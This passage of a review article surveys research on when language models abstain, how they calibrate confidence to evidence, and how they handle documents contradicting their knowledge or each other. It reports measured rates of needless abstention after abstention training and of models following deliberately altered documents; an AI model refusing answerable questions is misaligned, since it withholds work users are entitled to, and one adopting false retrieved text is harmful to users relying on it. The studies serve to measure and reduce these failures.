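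Liu and colleagues also interrupted the models during their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where some models had run out of space without reaching an answer, they could correctly abstain when interrupted. They could often explain what was wrong with the problem too, although the researchers revealed that it was unanswerable when asking for the explanation. At these points, models gave "I don't know" a lower probability when they went on to fail than when they went on to abstain. The researchers conclude that the tendency to abstain is present but usually too weak to stop the reasoning.

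The internal signal can be used to decide when to push a model towards abstaining, without retraining it. With this method, Qwen3-14B's abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 54% to 78%, while its accuracy on solvable ones fell from 66.6% to 65.0%. For the weakest model, abstention rose from 17% to 61%, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

### The cost of closing the gap

Gu and colleagues retrained their two models to decide whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, a method they call *Judge-Then-Solve*. The model first lists the information given, checks whether anything is missing and writes "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it writes "unanswerable", it must stop and abstain. The main part of the training reward is one point for a right answer or a justified abstention, zero for a wrong answer and minus one for a needless abstention.

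| Model and method | Noticed missing information | Abstained when it should | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek, with an instruction to check first | 56.5% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3, with an instruction to check first | 72.8% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
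| Qwen3, Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

After this training, the models abstained almost every time they noticed a problem. But a simple instruction gave Qwen3 most of the same benefit with far fewer needless abstentions. Judge-Then-Solve also lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points on the answerable questions that the models answered.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common under-specified questions are. If they make up 50 of every 1,000 questions, the trained DeepSeek model would give about 35 fewer unsupported answers than the unchanged one but refuse about 72 questions that it could have answered. The instruction alone would prevent about 17 unsupported answers and cause about 4 needless refusals. A hospital might still prefer the trained model if unsupported answers are dangerous enough.

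Tsvilodub and colleagues instead reward the model for stopping soon after it notices the gap. If the reasoning has n sentences and the kth is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the final response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (n − k)/n

A model that notices the gap in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after sentence 40 gets a reward of 0.625. If it abstains after sentence 12 instead, it gets about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by noticing the gap later, but the researchers found no sign of this.

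Across four small models, this training raised the abstention rate on unanswerable questions by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 14.7%). It lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about 3 points, while a simple length penalty lowered it by 9 and rewarding only correct responses lowered it by 2. The new reward's main advantage over rewarding only correct responses is therefore that it also made the reasoning 44% shorter.

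*Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Trace Inversion*, a method that needs no retraining. A model reads only the reasoning and reconstructs the question that the reasoning seems to answer. If this differs from the original question, the system abstains. In the pizza example, the reconstructed question might mention 12 slices, which would reveal the assumption. On average across nine datasets, the method's decisions to answer or abstain were right 70 to 76% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 48 to 61% for thresholds on token probabilities and 49 to 59% for thresholds on stated confidence.

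### The same question with different evidence

These methods mostly treat a question as either answerable or not. In practice, evidence often arrives piece by piece, and each piece can change the chance of a right answer. Li and colleagues measured this effect in October 2026 using evidence states, which pair one question with different parts of its evidence.

The researchers used three sets of questions. In the first, the model had to choose among four abdominal diseases for real emergency patients. In the second, it had to name the diagnosis in cases from the United States medical licensing exam. The researchers divided each medical record into the history, the physical examination, imaging and other tests, and always showed the history with some or none of the rest. The third set had general-knowledge questions that require facts from three paragraphs. When the researchers left out some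 of these paragraphs, they usually put irrelevant ones in their place, so the model couldn't tell from the amount of text what was missing.

A model answered ten times for each evidence state, and its success rate was the share of correct answers. The researchers then asked it to reply "A" if it had enough information to answer or "S" if it should seek more. They measured its confidence as the token probability of "A" relative to "S", which applies to the decision to answer rather than to the answer itself.

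*SuffiCE* trains the model to make its confidence in each state match its success rate over ten answers. The training penalty is the log score, which is proper, so the expected penalty is lowest when the confidence equals the true probability of answering correctly. This holds even though ten answers give only a rough estimate of that probability.

One exam case describes a newborn boy with a blocked bowel caused by Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray can show the blockage, but a biopsy is needed to confirm the cause. Qwen3.5-9B had these results:

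| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 96% | 50% |
| History and physical examination | 40% | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Before training, the model had near-total confidence that it could answer from the history alone. After training, its confidence was still too high without the biopsy, but adding the biopsy raised it sharply, while adding the X-ray barely changed it.

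### Why calibration isn't enough

Li and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated and still have a large error within each question. For one question with m evidence states, their result is

average squared error = (average confidence − average success)² + (1/2m²) Σ δₛₜ²

Here δₛₜ is the change in confidence from state s to state t minus the change in success, and the sum is over all ordered pairs of states. The formula follows from the definition of variance. The mean squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors, and that variance can be calculated from the δs, which are the differences between the errors in each pair of states.

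Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time without a biopsy and 100% of the time with one, but reports 60% confidence in both cases. The first term is zero because the average success rate is also 60%. A model that reported each question's average success rate in this way would be perfectly calibrated. The second term is 0.16 because adding the biopsy raises the success rate by 80 percentage points but leaves the confidence unchanged. This term can be reduced only if the confidence responds to the biopsy.

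Training on the log score reduces both terms. Li and colleagues prove that the sum of the two terms is at most half the gap between the model's average log score and the best possible one, measured in nats.

However, even an ideal reasoner's confidence can't exactly track its success rate for every patient. If a patient at the clinic is healthy, the answer "healthy" is right both before and after a negative test, so the success rate is 100% both times. A Bayesian's confidence should still rise from 90% to 98.8% after the test, because the Bayesian doesn't know the true diagnosis that the researchers use to measure success.

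### How well the training works

The table gives results for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the four models in the study. "Recalibrated" means the researchers adjusted the untrained confidence to fit the success rates without changing the order of the cases. The *change correlation* measures how closely changes in confidence match changes in success when the model gets more evidence, with 1 being a perfect match.

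| Questions | Measure | Untrained | Stated number | Recalibrated | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients | Brier score | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| | Change correlation | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Exam cases | Brier score | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| | Change correlation | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
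| Three-paragraph questions | Brier score | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| | AUROC | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| | Change correlation | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

SuffiCE had the best result on all three measures for every model and set of questions. Recalibration alone accounts for much of the improvement in the Brier score. The clearest gain is in the change correlation on the three-paragraph questions, while the gains on medical cases are smaller.

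In some of the three-paragraph questions, each paragraph supplies a name needed to use the next. On these questions, an untrained model's confidence rose with every useful paragraph, whether or not the question had become answerable. With the first two paragraphs but not the last, its confidence was 71% and its success rate was 6%. After training, its confidence with the same two paragraphs was 16%.

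Variety in the training evidence was important. A version trained only on complete records did worse on every measure, even with the same number of training steps. It had learned which questions were hard, but its training included no examples with missing evidence.

The trained confidence may not carry over to a new kind of case. After training on the exam cases, Qwen3.5-9B had a Brier score of 0.167 on the emergency patients, worse than the 0.124 it had without training. Its AUROC still improved, from 0.69 to 0.75, so it ranked the cases better even though its probabilities were less accurate. Training on the emergency patients improved both measures on the exam cases.

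The study also tested models from 2026 before any such training. With the same prompt, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three sets of questions, while Qwen3.8-27B and the larger Kimi K2.6 were underconfident on all three. Developers therefore can't correct every model by lowering its confidence. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

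### When is the evidence sufficient?

Gu and colleagues call a question answerable only if the text supports exactly one answer. Li and colleagues instead measure how sufficient the evidence is by how often the model answers correctly from it, so the same text can be enough for one model but not for another. Given the same evidence on the same exam cases, Qwen3.5-4B was right 44% of the time and Kimi K2.6 was right 71%.

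A model can succeed with incomplete text because of its *parametric knowledge*, what it can answer from training alone. If the paragraph that names a country's capital is missing, the model may know the capital anyway, and refusing to answer would then be pointless. The stricter definition is also hard to apply to medicine, where evidence rarely leaves only one possibility. Even a positive result on the clinic's test is compatible with both "sick" and "healthy".

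Whether an input contains enough information depends on which model is answering, but a different model can learn to judge it. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to predict when Kimi K2.6 would succeed. Its Brier scores were at least as good as those of Kimi K2.6 trained to predict its own success. A 4-billion-parameter model did much worse.

There are still good reasons for a model to abstain when its answer would probably be right. The knowledge stored in its parameters may be out of date, and if it saw some of the published exam cases in training, its success on them may overstate how well it would do with new patients. A high success rate can also obscure which patients the errors affect. If a program tells all the clinic's untested patients that they are healthy, every error falls on a patient who is sick.

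The user may also need an answer that comes from the record. Suppose a doctor asks for a patient's blood type and the record doesn't include it. A model could often be right by guessing the most common type, but the doctor can't safely order a transfusion based on a guess. Under Chow's rule, a large enough penalty for mistakes would make the model abstain. If the penalty is smaller and the model answers, the doctor at least needs to know that the blood type didn't come from the patient's record.

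## How do language models handle contradictory sources?

A language model may receive a text that contradicts its parametric knowledge, or two texts that contradict each other. Both happen in *retrieval-augmented generation*, where a system searches for documents and adds them to the model's prompt. In May 2024, for example, Google's search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce because it had retrieved a joke from a forum.

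Bayes' rule treats both conflicts the same way, by weighing how reliable each source is. A prompt rarely includes reliability figures, so the model has to judge reliability from the text and from how sure it is of its own answer.

### A document against the model's own knowledge

In a detailed early test, *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou asked six models 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each model answered once without a document and again with one, which the researchers had usually altered. They multiplied doses and other numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved dates by up to 100 years and changed names to varying degrees, so that "Bob Green" might become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

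The table covers the cases in which only one of the two sources was right.

| Model | Followed the wrong document | Kept its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 7% |
| Llama-3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

All six models tested on ClashEval were much more likely to follow an incorrect document than to disregard a correct one. This could be sensible where documents are nearly always right. ClashEval deliberately contains far more errors than an ordinary search would return, so these rates don't show how often models make these errors in normal use.

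The models were less likely to adopt a false value the further it was from their own answer. They also followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a higher token probability. The rate fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points for every 10-point increase in that probability, depending on the subject.

Both trends go in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but they don't show that the models gave each source the right weight. If every document were right 90% of the time and the model's confidence were calibrated, the model should follow the document when its confidence in its own answer is below 90% and keep its own answer when it is above. The gradual decline in ClashEval might occur because some documents look more reliable than others, or because models give their own confidence too little weight.

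Wu and colleagues also tried a correction that chooses between the model's answers with and without the document. They ranked each answer's token probability among other answers produced the same way, and kept the answer without the document if it ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Its score for wrongly following documents fell from 0.304 to 0.107, but its score for wrongly ignoring them rose from 0.021 to 0.085. These figures imply that the correction would do more harm than good if the document were right in more than about three quarters of conflicts.

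Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability Across Parametric and External Knowledge*, assumed that supplied text is always factual. They replaced the answer in a passage with a different one and marked a model wrong for giving the original answer, though ClashEval would count that reply as a success.

Kim and colleagues also gave models unhelpful passages and told them to abstain if they couldn't answer from their own knowledge. Llama 3 70B abstained on 43.3% of the questions it could answer reliably without a passage. Whether it abstained therefore seems to have depended more on the passage than on its own knowledge.

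### Why a fixed preference can't be best everywhere

Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that no fixed way of settling conflicts between sources can work well in every setting. They give a system 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so under Chow's rule it should answer when its best candidate is more than 50% probable.

Let f be the share of cases in which the document is right. A system that always follows the document has one average score when the document is right, S₁, and another when it is wrong, S₀. Its overall score is

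score = f × S₁ + (1 − f) × S₀

This is a straight line in f, as it is for any more elaborate method that doesn't use f to make its decisions. The formula assumes that settings differ only in how often documents are right, not in, say, how convincing the wrong ones are.

Suppose a document and a model disagree about a drug dose, and exactly one of them is right. A program asks the model for its own answer several times to check for consistency. The answers are consistent in 90% of cases where the model is right and 10% of cases where it is wrong, so consistent answers have the same likelihood ratio as a positive test at the clinic.

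| Method | Score if 5% of documents are right | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the document | −0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Always follow the model | 0.90 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Follow the model only if it is consistent | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best choice for someone who knows f | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If 95% of the documents are right, the odds that the model is right start at 1 to 19. Consistent answers raise them to 9 to 19, a probability of 32%. The program should therefore still follow the document. If half the documents are right, consistent answers make the model 90% likely to be right.

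The last row gives the value of the highest line at each f. The highest of several straight lines is *convex*, meaning that it can bend upwards as f increases but never downwards. A fixed method can match this curve over part of its length but falls below it wherever another method does better. The loss may be small. In this example, the consistency check is best for every f between 10% and 90%.

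### Why the size of a disagreement doesn't show who is right

A system could instead adapt to each question. *AdaCAD*, a method from 2025, compares the model's logits with and without the document and exaggerates the difference:

new logits = logits with document + α × (logits with document − logits without)

It sets α to the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the two sets of next-token probabilities. This divergence is a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ.

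Suppose a model gives dose A a probability of 90% and dose B 10% without the document, and the reverse with it. The divergence between the two distributions is then 0.37, and AdaCAD raises the probability of dose B from 90% to 98%. It does so whether the document corrected a mistake or introduced one.

By Bayes' rule, the divergence helps to decide between the document and the model only if some values are more common when the document is right than when the model is right. Otherwise its likelihood ratio is 1. The symmetry of the formula doesn't settle whether that is the case. If a model were usually hesitant when wrong and certain when right, for example, a large divergence would be some evidence in favor of the model. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the divergence carries such information.

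### One question with four sets of facts

Pham and Tran built a benchmark called *GRACE* to test these claims. Each question comes with facts from Wikidata, an online database, in four versions:

| Version | Facts supplied |
|---|---|
| Clean | The right ones |
| Broken | One fact on the way to the answer is missing |
| Wrong branch | False facts replace the ones that lead to the answer |
| Competing | Both the right facts and the false ones |

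The question and the model's own knowledge stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the facts. The main results cover 675 questions (2,700 cases) and two models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

AdaCAD's α measures how much a model's predictions with and without the supplied facts disagree. When those facts were wrong, α for the first token averaged 0.345 if Llama could answer correctly on its own and 0.343 if it couldn't. The size of the disagreement therefore didn't show whether Llama's own answer was right. This supports only part of the argument, because a full test would also compare conflicts in which the supplied facts were right.

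Across all questions, AdaCAD's α was 0.335 with wrong facts and 0.284 with clean ones, so the method pushed harder towards the facts when they were false. Some of this difference is expected, since clean facts agree with the model more often.

The next table shows the results for the 267 cases where Llama's own answer was correct and the supplied facts were wrong. The plain reader is Llama with an ordinary prompt that lets it use both the supplied facts and what it learned in training.

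| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 12.0% | 68.2% | 19.9% |
| Fixed α of 1 | 11.2% | 40.8% | 47.9% |
| AdaCAD | 12.7% | 17.6% | 69.7% |
| Pham and Tran's system | 32.2% | 51.3% | 16.5% |

AdaCAD mostly turned abstentions into errors, but it helped when the facts were clean. In that case, it was right on 92.8% of the questions that Llama could answer alone, compared with 81.1% for the plain reader.

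### Adding a prior for the document

Pham and Tran's own system works in four steps:

1. The model writes short notes about what it knows, six times over. A fact that appears in all six sets counts for more than one that appears once.
2. A small network, trained on notes that the researchers could check, estimates how likely each note is to be true.
3. The model reads the question, the supplied facts and the notes. It reports separately what the facts support and what its own knowledge supports.
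4. A second small program, the *selector*, gives each candidate answer a probability. It answers if the best one is above 50% and otherwise abstains.

The selector learned from data in which a quarter of the contexts were right. If a user expects a different share π, it adjusts every answer that comes from the supplied text:

new log odds = old log odds + log odds of π − log odds of 25%

If the user expects 75% of the texts to be right, the correction multiplies the odds by 9, so an answer from the text rises from 50% to 90%. The clinic could use the same kind of correction for a network from a hospital with more sick patients. When the selector raises the probability of the text's answer, it doesn't lower the probability of the model's own answer, although the two can't both be right when they conflict. Pham and Tran acknowledge that their formula is exact only for answers from the text.

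Each score below is Qwen's percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. *USC*, the best of the earlier methods overall, chooses the most consistent of several answers. *Astute RAG* relies more on the model's own knowledge.

| Method | All cases | Clean | Broken | Wrong branch | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 22.6 | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| Astute RAG | 21.7 | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
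| USC | 29.4 | 71.6 | 45.9 | −56.9 | 57.2 |
| Pham and Tran's system | 45.3 | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |

The new system's lead over USC comes entirely from the wrong-branch cases, since it did slightly worse on the other three versions. The overall score is also weak evidence of the value of an adjustable prior, because the true share of right contexts was 25%, the same as in training, so the adjustment was zero. The notes mattered more, because removing them lowered the score by 21.7 points.

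In a better test of the prior, Pham and Tran mixed clean and wrong-branch cases in different proportions and gave the system the true share each time. It beat the best earlier method by 25.7 points with 10% clean cases, 21.3 points with 50%, and 3.5 points with 90%, though the last lead was not statistically significant. They chose the best earlier method separately for each mixture, which makes the comparison harder for their system. Llama showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

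Outside GRACE, the results were weaker. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain an alteration, the system scored −29.1 with Llama. This was 11.1 points better than the plain reader, but abstaining on every question would have scored zero. The selector gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right.

The system also needs a model with some useful knowledge. On a set of questions about housing law, where the models' own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, while the plain reader scored 11.4.

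Someone must also supply the prior. A hospital could estimate it by checking how many documents in a sample of its collection are right, but the estimate would be misleading if the system later searched a different collection. The study tested only two models, so it isn't clear how much the notes would help larger models.

### When two documents disagree

Conflicts within the supplied text cause errors even when the text includes the correct information. In GRACE, adding false facts beside the correct ones lowered the score of the plain reader using Qwen from 70.5 to 46.5. Wu and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o and Claude Opus four extra related documents lowered their accuracy, but also made them less likely to adopt the error in the altered document.

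Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) studied this kind of conflict in *When Evidence Conflicts*, using 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had one web page supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions with neither page, with one of them, or with both in either order. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the token probabilities of "yes" and "no".

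| Pages supplied | Accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 15 points |
| Right page only | 92% | 6 points |
| Wrong page only | 43% | 46 points |
| Both, right page first | 83% | 8 points |
| Both, wrong page first | 71% | 17 points |

If two equally reliable pages support opposite answers, their likelihood ratios cancel, and the model should assign each answer the same probability as it would without them. Average accuracy is consistent with this when the page supporting the correct answer comes first, but not when the page supporting the wrong answer does. Reversing the order of the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers.

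Qwen3-8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol and given a correct page and an incorrect one. It answered "yes" with a probability of almost 100% when the correct page came first, and "no" just as confidently when the incorrect page came first. The order of the pages couldn't justify near-certainty in opposite answers. It would be only weak evidence even if the model had learned that search engines list better pages first.

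Average confidence changed little when the pages disagreed. Adding the wrong page to the right one lowered it by 5 or 6 percentage points, depending on the order. Adding the right page to the wrong one changed it by less than one point. These averages can hide large shifts between answers, because confidence here means the probability of whichever answer the model rates more likely. A model that goes from 95% "no" to 95% "yes" has the same confidence as before.

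The prompt may account for some of the errors. It instructed the models to answer from the supplied text, so a model that repeated a wrong page was following its instructions. The models also had to answer "yes" or "no" and couldn't abstain. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest model, was the least sensitive to order. Its accuracy differed by only 2.1 points between the two orders, and that difference wasn't statistically clear.

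A simple precaution would be to ask each question in both orders and have the model abstain if the answers differ. Based on the study's averages, this would cut wrong answers from about 23% of questions to about 14%, but the model would abstain on 19%. It wouldn't catch cases where both orders lead to the same mistake.

Han and colleagues instead combined the model's confidence with a detector that predicts confident errors. When the wrong page came first and the system answered about half of the questions, accuracy was 10.4 points higher than with confidence alone. But they trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, so this one learned only from cases with the wrong page first, and a real system wouldn't know which page was wrong. A detector trained on drops in confidence instead of actual errors was worse at spotting errors than the model's own confidence.

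Detecting a contradiction seems to be easier than responding well to it. In *ConflictScore* (2026), a method using GPT-5.4-mini identified 90% of the conflicts in a mixed set of examples and wrongly flagged about 4% of the examples without one. These tests used a different model and measured only conflict detection, so they don't show whether the same model would then answer cautiously.

### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

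In philosophy, *confirmation theory* studies when evidence supports a hypothesis. In its Bayesian form, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable, disconfirms it if it makes it less probable, and is irrelevant if the probability stays the same. For example, a positive test confirms that a patient has a disease, a negative test disconfirms it, and the color of the laboratory's door is irrelevant.

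*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o against these requirements by giving them supporting, conflicting, contradictory and irrelevant evidence. The models usually became more confident when the evidence supported an answer, but they mostly failed to lower their confidence in the same way when it counted against the answer, or to ignore irrelevant evidence. Both models are old, so the results may not hold for current ones. Han and colleagues' results suggest that at least some small models from 2025 still respond poorly to opposing evidence.

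Another test applies to *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests whether this learning is Bayesian using the *martingale property*, which requires a reasoner's current prediction to equal the average of its possible next predictions.

Suppose a reasoner starts with a flat prior over a coin's bias and sees three heads and two tails. The probability of heads is then 4/7. It will become 5/8 after another head or 4/8 after another tail, and the average is

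4/7 × 5/8 + 3/7 × 4/8 = 4/7

If a model's predictions tend to drift as it generates more coin tosses itself, it isn't doing Bayesian updating on those tosses. The absence of drift doesn't prove that it is, because a program that always answered 4/7 would also pass this test without learning anything. Sensitivity to the order of the tosses is another warning sign, since a Bayesian with a flat prior would give the same probability after any arrangement of three heads and two tails.

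Models can come close to Bayes' rule in tasks designed to test this. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses work by Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, who compared small neural networks with exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tests they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". According to the paper, such networks can approximate a Bayesian posterior, but this doesn't make training itself a form of Bayesian updating over the network's weights. The paper also describes a 2022 theoretical result in which an ideal predictor learns from its prompt as a Bayesian would. That result depends on assumptions about the training data and doesn't cover every prompt in ordinary language.

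A program outside the model can also apply Bayes' rule to the model's probabilities. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measure the probability a model assigns to a claim's wording after a description of true statements, and again after a description of false ones. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, plus the prior log odds, gives the log odds that the claim is true. Anything that lowers both probabilities by the same factor, such as a rare name, cancels out.

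Across eight languages, this score had a lower average calibration error than the nine methods it was compared with. It also had the lowest average Brier score, at 0.2405, but always reporting 50% would have scored 0.25. It separated true claims from false ones much better in English than in Hindi or Thai. It therefore seems too weak, at least in Hindi and Thai, for deciding whether a model or a document is right.

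### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Training can bring language models' belief updates closer to Bayes' rule. *Adaptive Domain Models* (2026) describes how Qiu and colleagues trained language models on examples from a program that follows the rule, after which the models updated their beliefs better in recommendation and shopping tasks. *Adaptive Domain Models* adds that successful imitation is evidence only about the behavior tested.

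*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examines whether fine-tuned models do more than imitate. In its main task, a model recommends flights after seeing a few of a user's choices. A model trained on a Bayesian program's answers behaved almost like the program, while one trained on the true answers did not.

This may be because a Bayesian answer reflects only the evidence so far, whereas the true answer depends on things the model can't see. After a positive test at the clinic, a Bayesian teacher would give a 50% probability of disease every time. The true answers would vary between "sick" and "healthy", and in a sample of 20 patients, it wouldn't be unusual for 13 or more to be sick. With enough data and a proper scoring rule, training on either kind of answer should lead to 50%, but the teacher's answers are less noisy.

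The study also found that the model with the Bayesian teacher encoded quantities from Bayes' rule in its middle layers and partly used them to make its recommendations. Transferring these beliefs from one model to another carried over part of the advantage. This is stronger evidence than matching answers alone, but the models' choices also depended on something else.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the approach to asking questions. Its teacher keeps a probability for each possibility and asks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most. In one version, the language model learns to write down these beliefs before it acts. The tasks include guessing a hidden word and recommending films.

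When documents conflict, a teacher that can supply the right probabilities is hard to find. In a word game, a program can calculate how probable each reply is for every possible word. No one has comparable figures for two web pages that disagree about exercise and cholesterol. Li and colleagues needed no such teacher because they trained a model's confidence on its own success rate, but they tried this with missing evidence, not contradictory sources.
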